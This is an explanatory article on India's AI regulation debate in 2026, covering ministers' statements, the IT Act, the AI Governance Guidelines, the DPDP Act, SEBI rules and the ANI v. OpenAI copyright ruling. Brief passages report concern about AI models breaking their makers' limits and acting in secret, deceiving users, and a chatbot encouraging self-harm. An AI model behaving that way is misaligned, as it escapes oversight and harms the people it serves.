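# Does India need a new AI law? Minister Vaishnaw's June 2026 statement and the debate over it

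## What Vaishnaw said in June 2026 and how India makes rules for AI

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's Minister for Electronics and Information Technology, told the Press Trust of India (PTI) news agency that artificial intelligence requires a new law. India has no Act of Parliament on AI. The government has so far dealt with the technology through the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main statute on electronic records, cybercrime and online platforms, and through rules, notices and guidelines from ministries and regulators. As recently as December 2025, Vaishnaw's ministry wanted to rely on existing laws as far as possible, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a newsletter for privacy professionals. His remark reopened the question of whether India should pass a separate AI Act or keep adapting its existing statutes.

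### The interview

In an interview published by Rediff as *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026), PTI asked Vaishnaw whether India would look at a dedicated AI law or continue amending the IT Act. He called the topic very complex and acknowledged that the government had done certain things under the existing Act, but said, "I do think that there is a requirement for a new law". His reason was that conditions in the age of AI differ greatly from those of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act.

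Some later accounts misdate the conversation. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, dates it to 11 June, but the PTI story on Rediff is time-stamped 8.14 pm on 9 June and says the minister spoke "on Tuesday".

Most of the press also reported him as less definite than he was. PTI reported in its opening sentence that he believed a new legal framework "may be required". Other outlets then repeated "may" in their headlines, including exchange4media in *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) and CIO Insider in *India May Need Dedicated AI Legislation, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). The technology-policy site MediaNama instead reported that he had called for a law outright, and had thereby reversed both his ministry's position and a reply he gave Parliament in 2023. Azdhan (2026) reposted MediaNama's headline on 11 June in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI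 Law*.

MediaNama's wording is closer to what Vaishnaw said, since he did not use "may" when he spoke about the need for a law. But he was giving an opinion ("I do think"), not announcing a government decision, so the cautious headlines describe the status of his remark fairly well even though they blur its content. Caution also has a precedent, because NDTV had already reported by 2024 that he had called for a new law against deepfakes and AI-driven misinformation, and no such Act followed.

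It is also not entirely clear what he meant by "a new law". The interviewer contrasted a dedicated AI law with amendments to the IT Act, but replacing the whole Act would fit his answer equally well. Nadkarni raises this possibility, noting that a revamp of the Act has been in the works for some time and might include AI provisions. If anything, the argument that the Act is too old for AI supports this reading, because the Act may be too old for other things as well.

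Vaishnaw said the government was talking to industry and would balance innovation and regulation so that "innovation keeps happening, while our citizens remain safe". Few people in the debate would object to that aim, but he did not say which AI systems a law would cover, or whether it would apply to the companies that build AI models, the platforms that carry their output, or the businesses that use them. He also did not name a regulator, specify penalties or give a date.

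### The minister, the ministry and its Secretary

Vaishnaw is the minister for Electronics and Information Technology, Railways, and Information and Broadcasting (Digital India, *Budget 2026-27 announces the launch of India Semiconductor Mission (ISM) 2.0*, 2026). The first portfolio matters most for AI because the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) administers the IT Act and would draft an AI law.

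The senior official at MeitY is its Secretary, S. Krishnan. In India, a Secretary is a career civil servant who runs a ministry under its minister. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that when reporters asked Krishnan on 3 July 2026 about the timing of an AI law, he said officials can "prepare draft legislation" but he could not comment on when it would come out. Ministers, and then Parliament, decide that.

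### What the IT Act is for

Parliament passed the IT Act so that people could do electronically what the law had until then expected them to do on paper. The Gazette of India's *The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) opens by listing its purposes, which are to give electronic commerce legal recognition, allow electronic filing of documents with government agencies, and amend older laws on crime, evidence and banking to match. The drafters followed a model law from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. Much of the original text concerns digital signatures and the authorities that certify them, with a chapter on offences such as hacking and a single short section protecting network service providers from liability for other people's data. The Act deals briefly with automation in section 11, which makes a sender responsible for any message from "an information system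 programmed by or on behalf of the originator" to run automatically. The Gazette of India's *Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (2008) was the major amendment, and it made the statute much more of an internet law. It added offences such as identity theft and cyber terrorism, gave the government power to block online content, and rewrote the protection for service providers into the present safe harbour, which shields a platform from liability for its users' content if the platform meets certain conditions. It also added section 66A, on offensive messages, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2015. Vaishnaw is therefore right that the statute dates to 2000, but many of the provisions that matter most to online platforms date from the 2008 amendment, which still predates generative AI by more than a decade.

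### Four kinds of instrument

Whether India has rules for AI depends on what counts as a rule. The government uses four kinds of instrument, which differ in who makes them and what a company risks by ignoring them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Does Parliament vote? | What happens to someone who disobeys | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | Yes, in both Houses | Prison, fines or compensation, as the Act provides | IT Act |
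| Rules under an Act | The central government | No, unless members move to change or cancel them | Loss of a legal protection, or a penalty under the parent Act | IT Rules of 2021 |
| Advisory | A ministry or regulator | No | Usually nothing under the advisory itself | Reserve Bank of India advisories on AI and cyber risk |
| Voluntary guideline | A ministry | No | Nothing | AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 |

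India has regulated AI mostly through rules. Section 87 of the IT Act, as printed in the Gazette of India, lets the central government make rules by notification "to carry out the provisions of this Act". The government must then lay them before each House of Parliament for thirty days of sitting time. This is a weak check, because the rules don't need a vote in favour and lapse or change only if both Houses agree within a set period. Even then, anything officials have already done under the rules stays valid.

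MeitY used this power in February 2026 to amend the 2021 rules on online platforms (the IT Rules) without needing a bill. The amendment defined synthetically generated information, the official term for computer-made or computer-altered audio and visual content that looks authentic. It also required platforms to take down such content within three hours when a court or a competent authority flags it, as Rediff reports.

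The same section allows the government to make rules only to carry out the Act, so it cannot use them to create a scheme that the Act does not provide for. A company that thinks a rule goes too far can ask a court to strike it down. This limit is the main legal difference between the two options that PTI put to Vaishnaw. Amending the rules is quick, but the amendments have to fit within a statute about electronic records and the services that carry them. A new Act would only have to comply with the Constitution.

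The sanction for breaking a rule can also be indirect. Nyaykosh's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, a government database entry that pairs each duty with its penalty, shows how this works for an intermediary, a service that receives, stores or transmits records for someone else. An intermediary that fails to meet the due diligence duties in the IT Rules loses safe harbour and becomes liable for what its users post. Whether it then faces any consequences depends on the content and on whether anyone sues or prosecutes. Section 45 of the Act sets a residual penalty for breaches that have no penalty of their own.

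A ministry or regulator uses an advisory to recommend conduct. The recipient may formally decline, but how freely it can do so in practice depends largely on who sent the advisory and who received it. Nadkarni reports that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, confirmed in June 2026 that it had issued advisories related to the most capable AI models. It had also issued a directive giving banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against cyber risks from such models. The Reserve Bank licenses and inspects the firms it writes to, so ignoring an advisory is riskier for a bank than for a software company that has no licence to lose.

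The name of a government document also does not always show how much force it has. CERT-In, the national agency for responding to cyber incidents, issues directions under section 70B of the IT Act, and Nyaykosh lists up to a year in prison among the penalties for failing to comply with one. MeitY can get a similar effect by citing the safe harbour rules in section 79. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June 2026, the ministry gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not attract action under that section and asked it to hold back the Indian launch in the meantime, according to Nadkarni. Such a request puts heavy pressure on a company whose business depends on not being liable for its users' messages, but would put less on one that does not rely on that protection.

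MeitY published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025 as a set of voluntary principles. Disregarding them is not itself illegal and carries no penalty, although the same conduct may break another law.

### From consultation paper to a law in force

A new Act goes through a much longer process than a change to the rules. A ministry often starts with a consultation paper, which describes a problem, sets out options and invites comments without committing the government to anything. Officials then draft a bill with the Law Ministry and may publish it for another round of comment. The Cabinet, the group of senior ministers under the Prime Minister, must approve the bill before a minister introduces it in Parliament.

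Parliament has two Houses. Voters directly elect the members of the Lok Sabha, and state legislatures elect most members of the Rajya Sabha. The minister can introduce an ordinary bill in either House. Members may send it to a committee, which can take evidence and propose changes. Both Houses must then pass the same text, and the bill becomes an Act when the President assents.

An Act may not be enforceable as soon as the President assents to it. Indian Acts commonly let the government choose the starting date, which it announces by notification, and it can start different sections at different times. The IT Act is one example. Pramod Mahajan, then the IT minister, introduced the bill in 1999, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*. The President assented on 9 June 2000, and the government brought the Act into force on 17 October. The 2008 amendment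 received assent on 5 February 2009, according to Casemine's *Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (2009), and it also left the starting date to the government.

More recent laws have been slower to take effect. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, India's privacy statute, in 2023, and according to Nadkarni it takes full effect on 13 May 2027. Such delays occur partly because a modern regulatory Act usually needs its own rules, and sometimes a new regulator, before anyone can comply with it. If an AI law took as long, one passed in 2027 would not fully bind companies until about 2031.

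By early December 2026 the process had not completed its first stage. On 8 October Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper within a month, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was late.

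## What the government did next, June to December 2026

In the six months after Vaishnaw's interview, the government spoke more and more firmly about an AI law, but by early December 2026 it had published neither a draft bill nor the consultation paper Vaishnaw had promised for early November. Krishnan, the MeitY Secretary, made most of the government's statements in July, and Vaishnaw returned to the subject in October.

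### July: Krishnan talks about drafting

On Friday 3 July, Krishnan spoke to reporters at a cybersecurity event in Delhi run by the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association. The Pioneer quotes him as saying "now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". The newspaper's headline dropped "probably" and "look at". *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) quotes a softer version: "We may need to make a new law."

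Vaishnaw had argued in June that the IT Act was too old for AI, but Krishnan thought existing law had been adequate so far. The ministry had dealt with its first worries about AI, including deepfakes, by writing new rules under existing Acts. He wanted a fresh look because the technology was changing and bringing new threats. On that view, a new law would add to the existing rules and need not replace them.

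Krishnan also said this was not a change of mind, and that he and the minister had always meant to look at AI regulation when the time was right. The government's statement to the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 partly supports him. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the government said India did not need a single cross-sector law at that stage, which left room for one later. But the government also said its framework could rely on existing laws and sector regulators. Barely half a year later, the ministry's most senior official was no longer sure of that, so the position had clearly changed.

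In the same conversation, Krishnan said that many providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and traffic, do not register in India and serve Indian customers from other countries. He said the government would need technical as well as legal solutions for them. An AI law could have the same problem with developers that offer their models from abroad.

On 9 July, six days later, Krishnan went further. According to Nadkarni, he said the government would start discussions with different stakeholder groups and begin drafting AI regulation. Nadkarni took this as a sign of concrete action rather than a routine consultation, but noted that the new instrument's form, scope and relationship to existing statutes were still open.

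That reading now looks generous. No draft had become public by early December, though officials may well have been drafting in private. In October the minister was still talking about asking for a consultation paper, which normally comes before a draft. The government seems to have been further along in planning how to use AI than how to regulate it. Krishnan said ministries had already sent in about 762 suggestions on where and how to use AI.

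Parliament sat from 20 July to 13 August, and the government did not introduce an AI bill. In reply to a question about whether chatbots count as intermediaries, Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, told members that the IT Act is technology-neutral and already applies to AI. Only weeks earlier, Krishnan, the ministry's Secretary, had said that India might need a new law. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a law can apply to a technology and still provide for it badly.

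Three MPs put forward private members' bills on children's online safety during the session, but Nadkarni did not expect Parliament to take up any of them.

### 8 October: Vaishnaw promises a paper within a month

Vaishnaw set the first deadline on 8 October, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI. He said that within a month the government would release a consultation paper on regulating AI, which would form the basis for future regulations, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

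His wording suggests that the work had not gone far. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him as saying "I will request the department" to produce the paper, as if the ministry had not yet been told to. Ministers sometimes speak this way about work already under way. But if he meant it literally, he was giving officials a month to choose the options, write them up and clear them with other ministries. This was three months after Krishnan had said that drafting would begin.

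He also spoke that day of "regulations" and a "framework", but the reports do not show him promising an Act. Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026), which carries the PTI text, reports him saying only that the time had come for India to have such a framework. New rules under the IT Act would fit that description just as well as a new statute.

Vaishnaw had promised a document that would ask for views on regulation, which is a much earlier step than a framework or draft regulations. Some of the coverage made the promise sound bigger. The New Indian Express put "framework in a month" in its headline, and *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) calls the consultation paper's contents "the draft regulations".

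The reports largely agree on the themes he listed:

- **Safety in the use of AI**, including cybersecurity. Vaishnaw called safety the most important point.
- **Deepfakes**, which he described as a nuisance that could cause huge problems because their quality keeps improving and people believe them.
- **Harm to users**, including psychological disorders. The Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) reports him as saying that people had associated AI with certain disorders and that the consultation would look into this.
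- **Skilling**, meaning training and retraining workers, together with making sure that no section of society is left behind.
- **Industry's responsibility** for dealing with these risks, which he said had to be the primary one.

This is a mixed list. Skilling is mostly a matter for public spending and education policy, and a regulator could do little about it. MeitY already addressed deepfakes when it amended the IT Rules in February, so the paper would have to explain what those rules don't cover. Psychological harm is the least familiar item, and a rule that makes platforms take down bad content does not obviously help someone whose trouble comes from months of private conversation with a chatbot.

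Vaishnaw's reported themes leave out some large subjects. According to IANS, MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommended reviewing existing laws for gaps on liability, data protection, copyright, content authentication and the misuse of generative AI. Vaishnaw's themes cover the last two through deepfakes. In the reports, he does not mention copyright or data protection, and he touches on liability only in his remark about industry.

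In that remark, "primary responsibility" could mean legal liability, in which case companies would have to pay when their systems cause harm, and the law would be demanding. It could also mean that companies should manage the risks themselves while the government watches, which would be close to the voluntary guidelines India already has. The Free Press Journal reports that the feedback would help settle what technology companies are responsible for, so the government may not have decided.

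Vaishnaw also repeated that law alone cannot regulate AI and that India needs a techno-legal solution, meaning legal duties combined with technical tools such as watermarks and detection systems. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the consultation paper as the foundation of a techno-legal framework. A duty to detect deepfakes would depend on how well the available detectors work, so in drafting one the ministry would have to decide what a company owes when they fail.

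In the same speech he said the government planned to approve a list of firms and startups that could then compete for departments' AI projects, and to contract for computing capacity for five years. He put the demand at 10,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, with a first tender for 5,000. The ministry writing the rules would also be promoting the industry and helping to supply it.

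### 23 October: a clearer case for a law, a vaguer date

Vaishnaw returned to the subject on Friday 23 October at the broadcaster NDTV's World Summit in New Delhi. This time, EconoTimes reports, he said that AI's risks now warrant a law and additional regulation. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) also tied the consultation to a new law.

He had therefore changed his argument since June. Both arguments can support the same law, but they are reasons to put different things in it. If the problem is that the IT Act is too old, revising it and adding a chapter on AI might be enough. Risks serious enough to warrant a law are a reason to regulate the systems that create them, possibly including the most capable models, whose developers may not run platforms.

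According to EconoTimes, Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted the change in the government's position. One possible explanation appears in Andhra Jyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu newspaper report whose title means "A law to control AI?". It places his remarks in the context of worldwide concern about AI models that break the limits their makers set and act in secret, and of calls for strict laws from the heads of AI companies. This context comes from the newspaper rather than from Vaishnaw, but it fits with his insistence at the summit that AI must always stay under human control.

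He gave few details of the law. He named banking, finance, insurance, manufacturing and services as sectors that were adopting AI quickly, but did not propose any duties for them. He also urged the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He said the government would seek views from citizens, experts and companies, and the consultation paper would come out in the coming weeks.

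"Coming weeks" was less specific than what he had said on 8 October. He could have repeated the original deadline, which was still about two weeks away.

He did better on a promise he made at the same summit a year earlier. In October 2025 he said regulations on deepfakes would come "very soon" (NDTV, 2025), and MeitY amended the IT Rules about four months later. But MeitY could make those rules on its own authority, while an Act needs Parliament. He also said then that a law alone could not regulate AI, and he still holds that view.

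### December: the paper is late

The one-month deadline passed on 8 November without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was delayed and that MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper added that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption. This describes the timing and is weak evidence that the ministry itself gave those concerns as a reason.

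The reason MeitY gave has some merit, since AI models are changing quickly and officials who settled their questions about safety in October might reasonably want to revise them by December. But being slightly out of date does the least harm in a consultation paper, because it asks questions and respondents can point out what it missed. The models will also keep developing during the rewrite, so the ministry could give the same reason again in January. If officials find it hard to keep even a discussion paper current, that is an argument for an Act that sets broad duties and leaves the technical detail to rules, which the government can change faster.

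Ordinary slowness may explain part of the delay. A government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. The committee had still not prepared it in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The committee belongs to the commerce ministry, so this is only weak evidence about MeitY, but it suggests that the government tends to miss its deadlines for AI papers.

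### What a consultation paper would commit the government to

Publishing the paper would not bind the government or any company. After reading the comments, ministers could still choose an option that nobody had proposed or drop the idea. But companies and the public would learn for the first time which systems the ministry wants to regulate and whether it is considering a separate Act, a revised IT Act or more rules. The choice of questions would also matter, because an option that the ministry leaves out at this stage is less likely to get into a bill later.

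MeitY's previous consultation on AI led to voluntary guidelines, not a bill. The ministry published a report on AI governance for comment on 6 January 2025 and received more than 100 suggestions, as Prasada told the Lok Sabha that March, according to Storyboard18 (2025). It extended the comment deadline by a month, to 27 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation* (2025). MeitY released the resulting AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025.

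If the new paper appeared in January 2027 and the ministry took as long as before, it would reach its conclusions around November 2027, and work on a bill would follow. The government could move much faster, since no statute obliges it to consult before introducing a bill. In August 2025 both Houses passed Vaishnaw's online gaming bill within two days of its introduction. An AI bill could in principle pass as quickly, but MeitY would first have to decide what to put in it.

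## The case that existing laws are enough

Until 2026 the government's position was that India did not need an AI law. Officials held that Indian statutes are mostly technology-neutral. They forbid an act or a result whatever tool someone uses, so most of the harms people fear from AI are already offences. Officials also argued that the regulators of banking, securities or medicine know what can go wrong in their own fields better than a general AI authority would. In their view, detailed rules written too early would hold back a young industry and write into law an understanding of the technology that would soon be out of date.

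The argument that existing laws are enough is strongest for fraud. Someone who clones a man's voice and phones his mother for money commits cheating by personation under section 66D of the IT Act, and the offence would be the same if the caller imitated the voice without software. A separate offence of AI fraud would mostly give the defence a new argument, that the software did not count as AI.

### What the government told Parliament and the press

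In 2023 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government planned no AI law, a reply that Azdhan compared with his June 2026 remark. He was less categorical on 3 July 2024, when he told reporters at the Global IndiaAI Summit in Delhi that regulation was under discussion and needed political consensus, according to Outlook Business' *Discussions Around AI Regulations Ongoing; Political Consensus Required*. He said all sections of society had to understand AI's threats and potential, and "only then should we approach legal action". He was arguing about when to legislate, and his call for consensus suggests he was not sure that existing law was enough.

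On 6 December 2024, Rajeev Shukla, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked Vaishnaw whether the government was planning a law on the use of AI and, if not, why not. In his written answer, in MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), Vaishnaw responded to all five parts of the question in a single statement, without saying yes or no. He named hallucination (a model's confident false statements), bias, misinformation and deepfakes as challenges that AI poses. He pointed to the IT Rules, under which platforms can lose safe harbour, and to the DPDP Act. The IT Rules deal with misinformation and deepfakes on platforms, but he named no law that deals with hallucination or bias.

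When MeitY released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, Krishnan said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", as Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission* reports. He added that the government would "not be found wanting" if legislation were needed, according to a news report that Singit reposted. On 16 December he said a standalone law was unlikely at this stage and that the government would use the DPDP Act and intellectual property laws instead. The government was also still relying on the IT Act, which it had planned to replace with the Digital India Act. That replacement had stalled, according to the headline of Singh (2025), *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*.

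From 2024, when officials said India didn't need a new AI law, they nearly always added a qualifier such as "at this stage". But nobody in government had said what evidence would show that a law had become necessary, so outsiders had no way to tell whether it had.

### The AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) state the position most fully. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them after the ministry formed it in July 2025. The committee reported more than 2,500 public comments on the January draft, far more than Prasada had reported in March, so the two figures presumably count different things.

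The committee adapted seven principles, which it calls sutras, from a Reserve Bank committee's August 2025 report on AI in finance. They are trust as the foundation; people first, with humans keeping final control as far as possible; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that users and regulators can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Few governments would disagree with any of these except innovation over restraint, under which regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal.

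The committee argued that India did not need a separate law because existing statutes on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can govern the uses of AI. It wanted sector regulators to oversee those uses, and did not want to regulate "the underlying technology itself". It also judged at the time that the risks did not call for a new law. It saw India's main goal for now as using AI for growth and inclusion, and expected voluntary measures to produce evidence on which the government could later base binding rules.

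To show that existing law applies, the committee matched particular harms to statutes. Its list includes these:

| Harm | Laws the committee names |
|---|---|
| AI-generated sexual video depicting a child | IT Act, the criminal code and the Act on sexual offences against children |
| Impersonation by deepfake | The criminal code and the IT Act |
| Training a model on someone's personal data without consent | DPDP Act and IT Act |
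| Misleading advertisements about an AI service | Consumer Protection Act |
| Trading software that distorts a market | Securities and banking statutes, with regulators' guidelines |
| Discrimination by a recruitment tool | Acts on disability, transgender persons, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Tribes |

The list is convincing where a person uses AI to commit a familiar crime, but much weaker on recruitment. The four Acts protect particular groups, and none gives rejected applicants the right to know that software sorted the applications. Applicants who do not know this are unlikely to sue over how it scored them.

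The committee also proposed roles for three institutions. An AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. In April 2026 the government set up an inter-ministerial body for that purpose, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, and the existing AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and advise regulators. Enforcement would stay with the sector regulators, and the committee did not propose giving any of the three institutions the power to compel companies to act.

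Everyone else would rely on voluntary measures. The committee asked developers and businesses that use AI to publish reports on the risk of harm in India, set up a way for people to complain, and adopt industry codes and technical standards. Companies that did so might get access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity), government certification or technical help. Competitors, civil society and parliamentary committees might put pressure on those that did not.

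LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) calls the Guidelines hands-off, a description that fits the committee's treatment of developers better than its treatment of banks. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) made them sound stricter, writing in a December release that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But the Guidelines are voluntary, so they cannot allow or forbid anything. A sector regulator may be able to stop a risky deployment, but only under its own statute and only by a firm it supervises.

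### The gaps the committee admitted

The committee saw no need for an AI law, but it found many problems with the existing laws and said they urgently needed review. It recommended that Parliament amend the IT Act, because the Act's categories do not clearly fit the companies that develop, deploy and use AI. The Act's broad definition of an intermediary covers telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes, but the committee could not say how it applies to a system that generates content itself. It thought the safe harbour in section 79 would probably not protect many such systems.

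The committee raised similar doubts about data protection and copyright, and gave an example from medicine. India bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus because some parents use them to abort girls. AI models that read radiology images could also reveal the sex, so the committee wanted the government to review that law too.

The government's position was therefore that existing laws would be enough only after Parliament and the regulators had amended several of them. The committee scheduled those amendments for the medium term and new laws for emerging risks for the long term. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) still described the review of existing laws as an "urgent need" and acknowledged that it was not clear enough how liability should fall on developers, deployers and users. The practical choice is between one new statute and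 a series of amendments to old ones, which also need time in Parliament.

### The DPDP Act: a law still waiting to start

Officials often cited the DPDP Act as an existing law that covers AI, but its main duties were not yet in force when Vaishnaw cited it in December 2024 or when Krishnan did in December 2025. The government notified the rules under the 2023 Act only in November 2025, shortly after publishing the Guidelines, and phased them in over eighteen months. The provisions on the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act, took effect first, followed a year later by the registration of consent managers, firms that handle people's permissions on their behalf. The main duties on companies take effect last, in May 2027.

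When those duties start, a company will need a person's consent, or another ground the Act recognises, before it processes their personal data. It will have to use the data only for the purpose it stated, collect no more than that purpose requires and protect what it holds. These duties suit a bank's chatbot quite well, because the bank knows its customers, can give them notice and can say what it wants the data for. They are a poor fit for training a general model, because the developer collects text about millions of people it has no dealings with, for uses it cannot list in advance.

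Much will depend on the DPDP Act's exemption for personal data that people have made public themselves. MeitY's committee listed the scope of that exemption among the unsettled questions, along with whether limits on the purposes for which data can be used are compatible with how modern AI works. A broad reading of the exemption would let a developer train on most public social media posts without asking anyone, while a narrow one could make a large part of current training practice unlawful in May 2027. The committee lists training without consent as a harm the Act already governs, but its own discussion of the exemption does not fully support that.

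### SEBI: the firm answers for its tools

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's stock markets, moved faster, amending its regulations in February 2025 to make every firm it regulates solely responsible for the AI tools the firm uses. The responsibility covers the privacy and security of investors' data, the tools' output, and compliance with the law. It applies however little the firm uses a tool and whether the firm built or bought it, so a broker cannot blame the vendor if its software gives an investor bad advice.

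This is the best evidence for the sector-by-sector approach. SEBI already had a list of licensed firms, inspectors who understood the firms' business, and the power to suspend those firms, so it did not need a new Act or a theory of which models are dangerous. It continued this work with a consultation paper on responsible AI use in June 2025, which MeitY's committee cited.

But the rule binds the user of the AI, not the company that developed it, unless SEBI also regulates that company. In principle, brokers can press developers for test results and compensation clauses in their contracts. A large bank may well get them, but a two-person advisory firm will probably accept the vendor's standard terms and then be responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

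### ANI v. OpenAI: a 1957 statute meets ChatGPT

Copyright has so far been the hardest test of whether an old statute can cover AI. In November 2024, the news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, in the Delhi High Court. ANI claimed that OpenAI had infringed its copyright by copying and storing its articles to train AI models, and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The Copyright Act of 1957 has no express provision on AI training, as the law firm Fox Mandal notes in *Delhi High Court holds AI training to be prima facie fair dealing*.

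On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused ANI an interim injunction that would have restrained OpenAI until trial (*ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC*, 2026). He wrote that when Parliament passed and amended the Act, it "could not have imagined the vast technological advances" in AI, and that courts therefore had to fill the gap between technology and existing law.

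Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a law firm's analysis, explains how he filled it. He began with a point in ANI's favour, that storing an article electronically, even temporarily, counts as reproducing it. OpenAI admitted storing articles temporarily, so it needed an exception. It relied on section 52(1)(a), which permits fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research".

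Bansal first asked whether training was a permitted purpose. He held that a commercial purpose did not disqualify OpenAI, because Parliament had excluded commercial use only in certain other clauses of the section. He found the use private because the stored works were in a closed system that the public could not read. He also held that it could be research even though a machine did the learning, because courts may apply an old statute to things that did not exist when Parliament wrote it. He then found the use fair, because ANI had shown no use of its articles beyond training and no loss of subscribers or revenue, and he thought the benefit to the public was considerable.

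ANI's complaint about ChatGPT's answers failed on the evidence. Its examples dated from after the models' training ended, so they could not show that the models had memorised its articles. They looked more like the results of a live web search, and were not similar enough to ANI's wording to infringe. ANI's October 2024 offer of a $7.5 million licence to OpenAI also hurt its case, because the judge took it as a sign that money could compensate for any loss.

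The ruling's treatment of jurisdiction helps the case for existing laws. OpenAI argued that Indian courts could not hear the claim because its servers are in the United States. Bansal rejected this at the interim stage because ANI is based in Delhi, OpenAI serves users across India, and the alleged copying began with access to ANI's works from India. Krishnan worried in July about reaching internet companies that serve Indians from abroad. The court has since allowed a case against one such company to proceed under a 1957 statute, although enforcing an order overseas is harder than hearing a claim.

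The ruling also shows how hard it is to predict how a court will read an old law. Nine months earlier, MeitY's committee had read the same exception the other way. It wrote that fair dealing was restricted to non-commercial use and did not extend to research by organisations, so it might not cover much of modern AI training. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court also disagreed with the commerce ministry's copyright committee. The committee's paper had favoured a compulsory licence with royalties, while the judge thought that building large language models would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. Parliament had not decided between these policies, which left the choice to a single judge.

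The Delhi High Court judge in the OpenAI copyright case has not settled the question either. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist calls the decision potentially one of the most consequential on AI and copyright, but stresses that it is not a final ruling on the merits (Geist, 2026). In Asia IP's *Delhi HC's ruling in OpenAI copyright case*, the lawyer Rahul Govind warns against reading it as a blanket exemption for AI developers. For example, the judge did not decide whether the fair dealing defence covers pirated or paywalled material.

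Even this provisional answer took twenty months and 32 hearings, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. ANI appealed, and the High Court issued notice on 15 September 2026 (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal*, 2026). Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports ANI's argument that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not American fair use. Parliament could have decided whether training needs a licence and left narrower questions to the judges. Some delay would still have been unavoidable, because a new Act would also end up in court.

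### Testing and reporting

None of these laws requires a company that builds a general-purpose model to test it before release, for example to check whether it will help someone make a weapon, deceive its users or get round the limits set for it. The nearest duty is in section 10 of the DPDP Act, which lets the government designate a company as a significant data fiduciary if its handling of personal data carries particular risk. The company must then carry out impact assessments and undergo independent audits. These duties also don't take effect until May 2027, and they concern people's rights over their data, so a model could pass such an assessment and still give dangerous instructions.

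Existing law already requires organisations to report some incidents. CERT-In's 2022 directions require them to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days, and MeitY's committee noted that this covers AI systems built into cloud services, financial technology or critical infrastructure. The DPDP Act will add a duty to report breaches of personal data. But if a developer found in its records that its chatbot had encouraged a teenager to self-harm, with no security breach or loss of data, it would have no general duty to tell an Indian authority. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to fill this gap, but reporting to it would be voluntary.

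A defender of existing laws could reply that companies will test their models without being told to if they are liable for the harm the models cause. This is a good argument where victims know what happened and can prove it. ANI, a national news agency with a team of lawyers, could not show that the articles it cited had been in the training data, and an ordinary user would find that even harder. The Consumer Protection Act may not help much either, since its definition of a service excludes anything a company provides for free, and many people in India use ChatGPT without paying.

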